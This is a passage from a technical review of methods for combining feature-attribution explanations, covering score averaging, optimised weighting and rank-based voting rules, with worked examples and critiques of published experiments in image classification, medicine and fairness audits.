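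The size of that penalty depends on ε. Rieger and Hansen tried setting ε to 1, 10 and 100 times the average standard deviation and chose 10. At that setting, an average level of disagreement lowers a pixel's score by only about 9 per cent compared with no disagreement, so AGG-Var usually stays close to AGG-Mean.

Differences in sign cause more trouble than differences in scale. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compared three normalisations, two of which subtract the mean or the median of an explainer's scores before rescaling them. They warn that this can reverse a sign. Subtracting 1.83, the mean of the Integrated Gradients scores, turns the score of x₂ from 1 into −0.83, as though x₂ lowered the output. They also point out that two scores of equal size and opposite sign average to zero, so a reader cannot tell whether every method gave the feature a score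 of zero or the methods gave it opposite signs. AGG-Var does not help, because zero divided by a large spread is still zero. Rieger and Hansen kept only the positive scores in their main experiments, after checking that this hardly affected their measurements, so those experiments provide little evidence on how averaging handles conflicts of sign.

### Why an average beats its typical member

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by supposing that each prediction has a true explanation, φ\*. An explainer's error is the squared distance between its list and φ\*. If φ̄ is the average of the lists, the gap between φ\* and the list of explainer j splits into two parts:

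φ\* − φ⁽ʲ⁾ = (φ\* − φ̄) + (φ̄ − φ⁽ʲ⁾)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the explainers produces a cross term, 2(φ\* − φ̄) · (1/J) Σⱼ (φ̄ − φ⁽ʲ⁾). It vanishes, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. That leaves

(1/J) Σⱼ ‖φ\* − φ⁽ʲ⁾‖² = ‖φ\* − φ̄‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖φ̄ − φ⁽ʲ⁾‖²

The left side is the members' mean error, and the last term is their spread around the average. The average's error therefore equals the members' mean error minus their spread. Since the spread is never negative, the average's error is never larger than the members' mean error, and it is smaller whenever the lists differ.

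The three-feature function shows how much this helps. We take the true explanation to be the drops in output when each feature is set to zero, (3, 3, 2.5), and read each raw score as a prediction of the drop. This is harsh on Gradient, whose scores are rates, but averaging raw scores treats them the same way. The errors below are averages over the three features.

| List | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
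| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.33 |
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Average of all three | 4.67 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1.52 |
| Average of the first two | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.33 |

The three explainers have a mean error of 3.00 and a spread of 1.48, so their average has an error of 1.52. This is lower than the error of Integrated Gradients, the best of the three, but the decomposition does not guarantee that. An average beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the gap between the mean error and the best member's error. Here the spread just exceeds the gap of 1.33, mainly because two explainers put x₁ too high and the third puts it too low. Averaging only Gradient and Gradient×Input gives an error of 3.33, which is worse than using Gradient×Input alone.

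In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) use the triangle inequality to prove a similar bound, and conclude that by aggregating "we do better than when using one explanation function alone". The proof supports this only when that one function is picked at random. They also consider the median, which minimises the total absolute distance to the members and is the usual remedy for outliers. On the three-feature function, taking the median feature by feature gives (6, 1, 2.5), which is the same as the Gradient list, the worst of the three.

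Averaging cannot remove an error that all the methods share. Gradient and Integrated Gradients both give x₂ a score of 1, although removing it lowers the model's output by 3. Every weighted average of the two also gives x₂ a score of 1, so the error cannot fall below 1.33.

An average also depends on which explainers it includes. SmoothGrad with a little noise returns almost the same scores as Gradient on this function. Adding SmoothGrad as a fourth member therefore in effect counts Gradient twice, which moves the average to about (5, 1.5, 2.5) and raises its error to 2.08, above that of Integrated Gradients alone.

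φ\* may also not be unique. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that some models and inputs have more than one ground-truth explanation, for example one based on Shapley values and another on the smallest set of features sufficient for the prediction. The decomposition holds whichever list is used as φ\*, so it cannot show which one to use. Suppose the true explanation were the Shapley value with the zero baseline, (1.5, 1.5, 2.5). The average of the three lists would have an error of 3.35, still below the lists' mean error of 4.83. But Integrated Gradients would have an error of 0.17, about a twentieth of the average's. An analyst who has not decided what the scores are for therefore cannot know whether the average is better or worse than the best single list.

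### Rieger and Hansen's experiments

In practice nobody has φ\*, so Rieger and Hansen divided each picture into about 300 segments, deleted them in order of importance, and recorded how early the network's output fell. They averaged five explainers: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation (a variant of Gradient that removes visual noise) and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a network's convolutional layers. The table gives the scores on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Higher scores are better.

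| Network | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM, 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM, 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | Guided Backpropagation, 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM, 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad, 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The averages match or beat every individual method on all five networks, which is a stronger result than the decomposition implies. The margins are mostly small, and on ResNet50 AGG-Mean only ties with the best individual method. A better argument for averaging is that the best individual method changes from network to network, and someone who averages does not have to know it in advance.

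The advantage was less clear on simpler tasks. AGG-Mean did about as well as Guided Backpropagation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, but both averages did better on a similar network for pictures of clothing. Rieger and Hansen suggest that there is less uncertainty in the explanations to average away when the task is easy. They also note that the test is less reliable on the digit images because setting a pixel to black carries information in them.

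They also compared the heatmaps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. They write that the averages do not surpass the best single method, but in their table AGG-Var scores higher than every single method on all three networks tested. An average of only the two best methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, scored higher still on two of the three. Excluding weak methods evidently helps, but an analyst needs a reliable measure of quality to identify them. Agreement with people's markings measures plausibility, which is a poor basis for deciding which methods to exclude.

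Averaging had a clearer benefit against tampering. An attacker who knows the network can imperceptibly alter a picture so that its heatmap resembles another picture's. Rieger and Hansen attacked three explainers and their average, and the attacker always knew which explanation to fool. The attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.54 for the average and by 0.74 to 0.81 for its members. An attack on one explainer often fails on another, so fooling all of them at once is harder. Averaging therefore protects against someone who controls the input, but not against a provider who controls the explanation and can choose which methods to average, as Goethals and colleagues describe.

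### Choosing the weights

Equal weights make sense if all the explainers are equally good. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead calculate a separate set of weights for each prediction. The weights ω₁, …, ωₖ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Decker and colleagues also do without a true explanation. They minimise a quantity that one can measure on the model, of the form

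Q(φ) = E‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²

where γ₁ turns the scores into a prediction and γ₂ is the value that the prediction should match. For infidelity, γ₁φ is the change in output that the scores predict for a random perturbation, and γ₂ is the actual change. For stability, γ₁ leaves the scores as they are and γ₂ is the list for a slightly altered input.

Because the weights add up to 1, the combined list's error on each perturbation is the weighted average of its members' errors. Squaring and averaging over perturbations gives

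Q = ωᵀMω

where the entry Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the errors of methods i and j. Minimising this expression over the permitted weights is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly and exactly. For the three-feature function, with one feature removed at a time, M is:

| | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.33 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
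| Gradient×Input | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | −1.00 | 1.67 |

The diagonal contains the three errors from before. The −1.00 means that Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients tend to err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels some of the error. The best weights are 0.4 for Gradient×Input, 0.6 for Integrated Gradients and zero for Gradient. They give the list (3.6, 1.8, 2.5), whose error is 0.4² × 3.00 + 0.6² × 1.67 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.60, well below the plain average's 1.52.

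The optimised list still ranks x₂ last, although removing x₂ lowers the output exactly as much as removing x₁. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because all three lists give x₁ at least twice the score of x₂, and so does every weighted average of them. Faithfulness correlation again ranks the lists differently from infidelity, with Gradient×Input alone scoring higher (0.61) than the optimised list (0.13).

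The paper's improvement theorem is the earlier decomposition with weights added. The combined list's Q equals the weighted mean of its members' Q minus their weighted spread, which in the example gives 2.20 − 1.60 = 0.60. Optimising the weights gives the stronger guarantee that the combined list does no worse than the best single method on the perturbations used to find the weights, because giving all the weight to one method is allowed.

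A user wants the weights to work on other perturbations as well. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, weights fitted on m random perturbations come close to the best possible:

Q(fitted weights) − Q(best weights) ≤ C√(4 ln(16k/δ)/m)

Adding explainers barely loosens this bound, because their number k appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the bound takes four times as many perturbations. The constant C is also large, at least five times the bound that the proof places on any member's squared error. With seven explainers, 50 perturbations and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is then almost four times as large as that bound on the error, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the number of perturbations is raised above 770. Decker and colleagues used 50, and the evidence that so few are enough comes from their experiments.

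### How the optimised weights performed

They tested the fitted weights on 200 new perturbations for each of 500 ImageNet pictures. Each perturbation blurred part of the picture. The table gives the infidelity (lower is better) on DeiT, a transformer-based image classifier.

| Explanation of DeiT | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| EigenCAM, the worst single method | 0.568 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 0.449 |
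| Weights optimised for stability | 0.407 |
| GradCAM, the best single method | 0.385 |
| Weights optimised for both | 0.339 |
| Weights optimised for faithfulness | 0.335 |

The seven methods have a mean infidelity of 0.481, so the plain average does better than a typical method but worse than the best one. It also did worse than the best single method on the other four networks, though sometimes only slightly. Rieger and Hansen used different measures and explainers, so their results don't necessarily conflict with these. Three of Decker and colleagues' seven methods (Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input and GradSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP) have nearly the same infidelity on DeiT and rest on similar formulas. They may have pulled the average towards their shared errors, as the extra copy of Gradient did on the three-feature function.

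The weights optimised for faithfulness lowered infidelity by 7 to 13 per cent relative to the best single method on each of the five networks. On a ResNet18, the gain also held when the evaluation replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean instead of a blur. It did not hold for every measure of faithfulness. When Decker and colleagues removed the top tenth of the pixels, confidence fell further with Guided Backpropagation than with the faithfulness-optimised average, and it fell furthest with the average optimised for stability.

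Weights optimised for stability gave higher infidelity than the plain average on DenseNet121, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but lower infidelity on the two transformers. Weights optimised for faithfulness produced less stable explanations than the plain average on four of the five networks in the stability test. The paper's default is to optimise for both, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about both, but the user still has to decide how much stability matters relative to faithfulness.

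The best weights varied greatly from picture to picture, for many methods across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well. The variation also makes the explanations harder to compare. If one loan applicant's list came mostly from Gradient×Input and another's from Integrated Gradients, a difference between the lists might reflect the weights rather than the applicants. The paper's method takes the absolute value of every score before combining the scores, which makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

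On ResNet18, infidelity (lower is better) fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, then stopped falling. Combining gradient methods with methods that perturb the input worked slightly better than either kind alone. Finding the faithfulness weights took about one second per picture. Finding the stability weights took 8 to 37 seconds because it requires new explanations for many altered inputs. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combined explanation, and they recommend using a diverse set.

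### Weighting by agreement or by stability

If no measure of faithfulness is available, one might trust the explainers that agree with the others. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, convert each list to ranks and give more weight to explainers whose lists align with the rest. To measure alignment, they check whether cases that are close together according to one explainer's lists are also close according to another's. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies and divides by the same sum of weights, so the weights cancel. This is presumably a misprint, because the reported results differ from those of the plain average.)

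Their test used the combined ranks to weight features in a nearest-neighbour classifier, on the theory that good explanations should help it predict. With a separate explanation for each case, AGREE matched or beat plain rank averaging on seven of eight datasets. With a single explanation for the whole model, it brought no significant improvement. But a nearest-neighbour classifier that ignored the explanations did at least as well as AGREE's case-by-case version on six of the eight datasets. The test also doesn't measure whether the neural network relied on the features that AGREE ranks highly.

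Weighting by agreement has the same weakness as adding SmoothGrad to the average. Methods with similar formulas produce similar lists, so they gain weight by agreeing with each other, while an accurate method that differs from the rest loses weight. The lead author, Pirie, later switched to weighting explainers by stability in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, on the grounds that agreement captured quality only indirectly. In tests of infidelity, the weighted average and the plain mean did better than the median or the single most stable explainer. The weighted average and the plain mean did about equally well when the explainers were about equally stable, since the weights hardly matter in that case.

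Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also found little benefit from more complex combinations. They combined twelve explainers of a ResNet-18, taking the maximum, minimum or mean of the normalised scores. On their test of faithfulness, where lower is better, the mean scored 0.023 and an average weighted by measured quality scored 0.024, against 0.051 for a typical single explainer. The weighted average took nearly 49 seconds to compute, and the mean about a tenth of a second. On each property they measured, a different single explainer beat all the combinations. They recommend combining explainers to get satisfactory results on every property at once.

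### Averages in medicine

Decker and colleagues repeated their infidelity test on three sets of medical images, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. On all three, the plain average did worse than the best single method, and the optimised weights did best.

Bhatt and colleagues average over patients as well as over explainers. Their method, AVA (Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents), explains a prediction by averaging the Shapley values of the most similar cases in the dataset, with more weight on closer ones. They liken this to a doctor drawing on experience with past patients. For a model that predicts sepsis from 17 features of intensive-care records, the average change in an explanation between similar patients fell from 0.47 to 0.31. One would expect this gain in stability, because similar patients share many of the same neighbours. They did not test whether AVA is faithful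 to the model. It may not be when a patient differs from the neighbours in the respect that drove the prediction, because averaging will tend to obscure that difference.

The same paper shows how an average can be harder to read than the explanations it combines. If one explainer gives (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each assigns importance to a single feature, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads it equally over both. The sepsis explanations also became more spread out under AVA. A clinician with little time might reasonably prefer a short list that is slightly less stable.

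A more ambitious approach trains the combination to match experts' markings. Zou and colleagues developed such a method for images of pneumonia and COVID-19, combining SHAP with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs, training a regression model to turn the explainers' scores into the outline of the object. Its heatmaps fell on the right object about as often as those of the other combinations, but it scored about 0.10 on the test of faithfulness, roughly twice as bad as a typical single explainer. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the centre of the picture and ignore the edges, apparently because the regression had learned where objects usually are. In a hospital, such a method could highlight a lesion that the diagnostic model had overlooked, making a correct guess look like a sound diagnosis.

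### Averages in fairness audits

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, propose using averaged scores to audit whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups of people, such as Black women and white men. For each person, they compute a weighted average of the SHAP and LIME scores, alter the person's data slightly several times, and record how much the averaged scores change. They then compare the groups, giving the most weight to the largest gaps.

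The measured disparity between groups depends on how SHAP and LIME are weighted. On American census data, SHAP alone produced the largest disparity, and an equal mixture produced one below the average of the SHAP-only and LIME-only results. Popoola and Sheppard see this as a sign that combining explainers stabilises the measurement, and they present the adjustable weights as an advantage.

The lower figure may reflect the averaging more than the model. By the triangle inequality, a mixture's scores can move no further than the weighted mean of its members' movements, and they move less whenever the members shift in different directions. This holds for fair and unfair models alike. An organisation under audit could therefore report a smaller disparity by changing the mixture's weights without changing its model. If the people affected receive explanations from SHAP alone, the disparity they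 experience is the one measured with SHAP alone. Reporting each explainer's disparity beside the combined figure would let readers see how much of the improvement came from the mixture.

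## Combining rankings by voting

Averaging requires scores on a common scale, and rescaling them can create new conflicts, as it did for x₃. An analyst can avoid rescaling by keeping only each explainer's ranking of the features and treating the rankings as votes. For example, two explainers whose scores are in different units can still both rank age first.

Ranks discard information about the size of the scores. Gradient gives x₁ a score of 6 and x₃ a score of 2.5, but its ranking would be the same if the scores were 2.6 and 2.5. In a model with a hundred features, most scores may be close to zero, so small errors determine the lower ranks. Some voting rules still count the gap between ranks 80 and 90 as much as the gap between ranks 1 and 11. Most methods also rank features by the absolute size of their scores, which hides disagreements about sign.

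### The voting rules

With m features, the Borda count gives a feature m − 1 points for each ranking that places it first, m − 2 for each that places it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. It then ranks the features by their total points.

Kemeny–Young selects the ranking with the fewest total inversions relative to the votes. An inversion is a pair of features that two rankings put in opposite order. Three features have six possible orders, which can be checked by hand, but 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) note in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that finding the Kemeny–Young ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

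Condorcet methods compare features two at a time. A feature that beats every other feature in these comparisons, each decided by a majority of the lists, is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method must rank it first. There may be no such feature, because one majority can rank A above B, another B above C, and another C above A.

The Schulze method is a Condorcet method that also produces a ranking when majority preferences form a circle. A path from feature a to feature b is a chain in which each feature beats the next by a majority, and *Split Cycle* (2020) defines the strength of a path as the smallest margin along it. Schulze ranks a above b if the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the strongest path back. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), computing the ranking for m features takes time proportional to m³, so the method is practical for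 long lists.

Reciprocal rank fusion comes from research on search engines. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, score each item by

Σⱼ 1/(k + rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the item's rank in list j. They fixed k at 60 after a pilot study and found that the exact value mattered little. Their case for the formula is empirical: it beat the best single ranking and a Condorcet method by about 4 to 5 per cent on average. With 20 features or fewer, 1/(60 + r) falls almost in a straight line, so the formula behaves much like Borda.

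On the three-feature function, Gradient votes x₁, x₃, x₂. Gradient×Input votes x₁, x₂, x₃, and Integrated Gradients votes x₃, x₁, x₂.

| | x₁ | x₃ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.0489 | 0.0484 | 0.0479 |
| Features beaten by a majority | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every rule returns the order x₁, x₃, x₂. Under Kemeny–Young, this order matches Gradient's ranking and has one inversion against Gradient×Input and one against Integrated Gradients, for a total of two, while the next best orders have three. All the rules put x₂ last because two of the three lists do. This is a mistake, since setting x₂ to zero lowers f by 3, as much as setting x₁ to zero and more than setting x₃ to zero.

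A change of units can upset even this result. If the analyst records x₁ in tenths and x₂ in tens, the other two lists stay the same, but Gradient's scores become 0.6, 10 and 2.5, so its ranking becomes x₂, x₃, x₁. Two of the three lists then put x₁ above x₂, two put x₂ above x₃, and two put x₃ above x₁. Each feature has one first place, one second and one third, so no rule can separate them. Ranking removes differences of scale between explainers, but Gradient's order still depends on the features' units.

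The rules can disagree on longer lists. Suppose two explainers rank feature B 50th and feature A 51st, and a third ranks A first and B 100th. Schulze and other majority methods put B above A, unless comparisons with other features change the result, while Borda and reciprocal rank fusion put A well ahead. Cormack and colleagues suspect that reciprocal rank fusion, their formula, did better because majority methods can let a majority of weak preferences overrule a much stronger one.

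Schulze has an advantage when features are near-copies of each other, as neighbouring patches of sky in a photograph may be. If x₃ came in four nearly identical versions that every explainer ranked next to each other, the top version would get 12 Borda points and x₁ only 11, but x₁ would stay first under Schulze. Schulze does not correct for near-duplicate explainers, because two explainers with nearly the same formula still count as two votes under every rule.

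### When a vote recovers a true ranking

A vote can do more than find a compromise if there is a correct ranking and each list is a noisy copy of it. The usual model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, assumes that a voter orders each pair of items correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and starts again if the answers form a circle. The probability of a ranking π when the true ranking is π\* is then

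P(π | π\*) ∝ φ^d(π, π\*), with φ = (1 − p)/p

where d is the number of inversions. Each extra inversion multiplies the probability by φ, so the probability falls exponentially with distance. If the votes are also independent, the probability of all of them together depends only on the total number of inversions. The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the fewest, which is the Kemeny–Young ranking.

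On the three-feature function with p = 0.8, φ is 1/4, so the winning order, which has two inversions, is four times as likely as either order with three. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the winning order would have a probability of about 66 per cent, and the two orders that put x₃ last, as the removal test requires, would have 17 per cent between them. Three votes therefore leave considerable doubt even when every assumption holds.

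Other rules need other assumptions. Borda's ranking is the most likely one if d is the sum of squared rank differences. Let σᵢ be the rank of feature i in a candidate ranking and Rᵢ the sum of its ranks in the votes. When the squares are expanded, only the term −2ΣσᵢRᵢ depends on the candidate, and it is smallest when the candidate orders the features by average rank.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) prove in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that every rule that adds up points by position picks the most likely winner under some model with independent votes. Their argument also covers reciprocal rank fusion, although nobody derived its formula that way. Under any such model, if two groups of votes have the same most likely winner, the combined votes must have it too. Several rules based on pairwise majorities can break this requirement, so they fit no such model.

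The Schulze rule, which they did not examine, fails the same test. Suppose that in one group of votes *a* beats *b* and *c* by 2 each, and *b* beats *c* by 10. In another group, *a* beats *c* by 8, *c* beats *b* by 6, and *b* beats *a* by 4. Schulze elects *a* in each group, but when the votes are combined, *b* beats both *a* and *c* and wins.

Schulze does have a guarantee for large numbers of votes. Caragiannis and colleagues show that any rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order will recover the true ranking under the Mallows model. The number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of items. But someone explaining a prediction usually has between two and ten explainers and cannot collect more votes at will.

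The assumption that votes are independent is harder to drop. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that if votes may depend on one another in any way, every voting rule is the best estimate under some model, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Milder dependence can be harmless, as Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015) show in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*. They study voters who form their opinions by averaging noisy estimates that they share with their neighbours. Under mild conditions, Kemeny–Young and Schulze still recover the true ranking as the number of voters grows. Borda does too if all the estimates are equally noisy, but many rules of its kind can fail when the noise levels differ.

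Their proof relies on estimates that are right on average, so that errors cancel when there are many voters. Explainers are not guaranteed to meet this condition. Gradient and Integrated Gradients both wrongly rank x₂ last, and adding methods with similar formulas would probably repeat the error.

The assumption of a single true ranking is also doubtful. If two explainers compute different quantities, as Sarpong and Commey say plain gradients and KernelSHAP do, combining their rankings by vote doesn't estimate either quantity.

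### A test on images

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented in April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested whether voting works better when the assumptions hold. They applied ten explainers to image classifiers, averaged the scores within 14-by-14-pixel patches, and combined the resulting patch rankings. They write the noise model in the general form exp(−γd), where d is the distance and γ controls how quickly the probability falls as d grows. They accept that neither this model nor independence holds exactly. Their example of d is the sum of absolute rank differences, for which neither Borda nor Kemeny–Young is the best estimate in general.

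To test independence, they trained separate networks on separate parts of the data and combined explanations of all of them. They report no meaningful difference from training all the networks on the same data. This result is useful to someone who wants to learn about the data from several models, but it doesn't show what happens in the usual case, where ten explainers are applied to one model. The ten here include Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference input back through the network) and two versions of SHAP, one built on gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. Because these methods are related, the number of independent explanations is probably well below ten.

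In the main experiment, they masked the 20 top patches with the average colour of the dataset and measured what the network could still do. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Lower is better in every column, because masking the right patches should hurt the network most. (The paper describes fidelity as a fall in performance and consistency as the share of predictions that change, but its scoring makes sense only if the figures are the accuracy and the unchanged predictions that remain.)

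| Explanation | Fidelity, all ten | Fidelity, filtered | Consistency, all ten | Consistency, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | – | 0.34 | – |
| Plain average | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

When all ten explainers were included, every voting method did worse than the best single explanation on both fidelity and consistency. Filtered votes, which used only explanations that fitted the noise model, beat the best single explanation on fidelity by 2 to 4 points but still did worse on consistency. Filtering made Kemeny–Young slightly less consistent. The results were better on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, where all four filtered votes beat the best single explanation on both measures.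 Filtered Borda, for example, scored 0.49 on fidelity and 0.55 on consistency, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 for the best single explanation (lower is better).

Xu and colleagues conclude that fit to the noise model decides whether voting succeeds, and their filter tests for this fit. Because the true ranking is unknown, they instead measure how far each explainer's ranking lies from the combined ranking, picture by picture. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether data follow a given distribution, then compares these distances with the noise model. The filter keeps the "top-n" explanations, using the smallest n that passes the test.

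The procedure measures how explainers vary around their consensus, which may be wrong. Ten explainers that all made the same mistake, with small random variations, could easily pass.

The test also needs to account for the number of rankings at each distance from the true ranking. With three features, one ranking has no inversions, two have one inversion, two have two inversions and one has three. With p = 0.6, a single inversion is therefore more likely than none, even though each individual ranking becomes less likely with distance. Comparing the distances with a plain exponential curve would reject votes that follow the model exactly. The paper does not describe how the test handles this.

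It also doesn't define a "top" explanation. If explainers are ranked by their fidelity on the test images, the voters are chosen with the same measure used to evaluate the result, and some of the improvement may come from dropping weak explainers. Dropping weak methods sometimes improved Rieger and Hansen's average without any noise model. An analyst may reasonably select explainers by fidelity, since measuring it doesn't require a true explanation, but should select them on one set of images and report results on another.

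The printed results cover only two cases, the full set of ten explainers and the filtered set. Results for every n from 2 to 10 would help to check the claim that a vote overtakes the best single explanation exactly when the test passes. The experiment shows that voting among selected explainers can beat the best of them on one measure of faithfulness, but it does not yet show that the noise model is the reason.

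### Weighting the votes by several measures

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, explicitly choose their weights by measured quality. They combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which returns an if-then rule for a prediction. They convert each rule into feature scores by counting how many dataset rows the condition on each feature excludes.

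For each prediction, they score the three explainers on complexity, faithfulness and stability, and turn the nine results into three weights with TOPSIS, a technique from management science:

1. Divide each measure by the square root of the sum of its squares over the explainers, which puts the measures on a common scale.
2. Form an imaginary ideal explainer from the best value on each measure, and an imaginary worst one from the worst values.
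3. Calculate each explainer's distance S⁺ from the ideal and S⁻ from the worst.
4. Give the explainer the weight S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻), which is 1 if it is best on everything and 0 if it is worst on everything.

Each feature's score is then the sum of wⱼ/rⱼ² over all explainers, where wⱼ is the weight of explainer j and rⱼ is the feature's rank in that explainer's list. Squaring the ranks makes first places count heavily. Even with Gradient excluded, x₂ would rise above x₃ on the three-feature function only if Gradient×Input had more than 6.4 times the weight of Integrated Gradients.

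The combined ranking is meant only to avoid the worst score on any measure. The team tested it with random forests on five datasets, three about credit, one about breast cancer and one about depression in students. They used ten predictions from each dataset, or five in some comparisons. On each measure they ranked the combined explanation and its three members from 1 (best) to 4, so a method that did no better than chance would average 2.5.

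| Dataset | Stability, combined | Stability, SHAP | Faithfulness, combined | Faithfulness, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Student depression | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

SHAP was the most stable method on almost every prediction. A method is stable here if its ranking changes little when the explainer gets a noisy copy of the training data, which is not quite the same as stability under small changes to the input. Someone who cares mainly about stability under noisy training data would do better to use SHAP alone.

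The combined ranking was more faithful than SHAP on two datasets and less faithful on three, but the margins mean little with so few predictions. The only statistically significant differences in this comparison were on the breast cancer data, where Anchor did worse than each of the other three methods.

The method also fell short of its goal on PAKDD2010, where it tied with Anchor for the worst faithfulness. With EDAS, an alternative way of setting the weights, it alone ranked last. The team had tried eight weighting techniques in preliminary experiments and reported the two that worked best.

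The combined ranking did best on complexity, but that result deserves some caution. The complexity formula is

(Σ 1/Rᵢ) · log(d + 1) · (1 + 0.5 · std(R))

where the Rᵢ are the ranks of the d features and std(R) is their standard deviation. Any ranking without ties contains the same numbers from 1 to d, so all such rankings have exactly the same complexity. Only ties can change the result. This may explain why a Condorcet version of the method came last on complexity on all five datasets: a strict order has no ties. A good score therefore says little about how easy an explanation is to understand.

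Chatterjee and colleagues use the same three measures to weight the explainers and to evaluate the combined ranking. Since TOPSIS gives more weight to explainers that score well on these measures, one would expect the combined ranking to score fairly well on them too. A measure not used in the weighting would provide a more independent test, but they do not report one.

### Penalising conflicts of sign

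Rankings by absolute size treat a score of −5 like a score of 5. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, put some of the lost information back. They explain neural networks on tabular data with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Layerwise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They take a weighted average of each feature's three ranks and multiply it by

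1 + 0.15n

where n is the number of explainers that disagree about the feature's sign. A lower result means a more important feature, so conflict pushes a feature down the list.

In their example, three explainers give a feature scores of v, v and −2v. Averaging the scores gives zero, even though each is at least v in size. Averaging ranks keeps the feature in the list. When one explainer's score has the opposite sign to the others, an average rank of 2 becomes 2.3, so a feature with an average rank of 2.2 whose signs all agree would overtake it.

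The penalty multiplies the average rank, so an average rank of 1 becomes 1.15 while an average rank of 10 becomes 11.5. The most important features therefore hardly move, although a conflict of sign matters most to a reader there. The final ranking also omits the signs, so the reader cannot tell a penalised feature from one that all the explainers ranked slightly lower. Showing the disputed signs beside the ranking would be more informative than any choice of penalty.

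The weights in the average can also behave oddly. Each explainer's weight for a feature is

σ(a) / √(|ā| · |aᵢ|)

where aᵢ is the feature's score, and ā and σ(a) are the mean and standard deviation of the explainer's whole list. A score near zero gets a large weight, which is deliberate, because it pushes unimportant features down. But |ā| is also close to zero when a list's positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and that list then dominates the average for every feature. With Integrated Gradients, this happens whenever the output is close to its value at the baseline, which is no reason to trust the method more.

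Vascotto and colleagues tested how stable the method's explanations were. They altered each input slightly without changing the predicted class. They called an explanation robust if its average rank correlation with the explanations of the altered inputs was at least 0.8 and the explanations of similar inputs were also stable. Their method produced a larger number of robust explanations than the plain average on three of eight datasets and a smaller number on four. On the remaining dataset, neither method produced any.

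They also checked whether explanations tend to be stable when three separately trained networks agree on a prediction. On this test, their method did better than the plain average on four of seven datasets. They did not measure faithfulness, so although the penalty is a sensible answer to the cancellation problem, there is no evidence yet that it makes the ranking more faithful to the model.

### When there are only two voters

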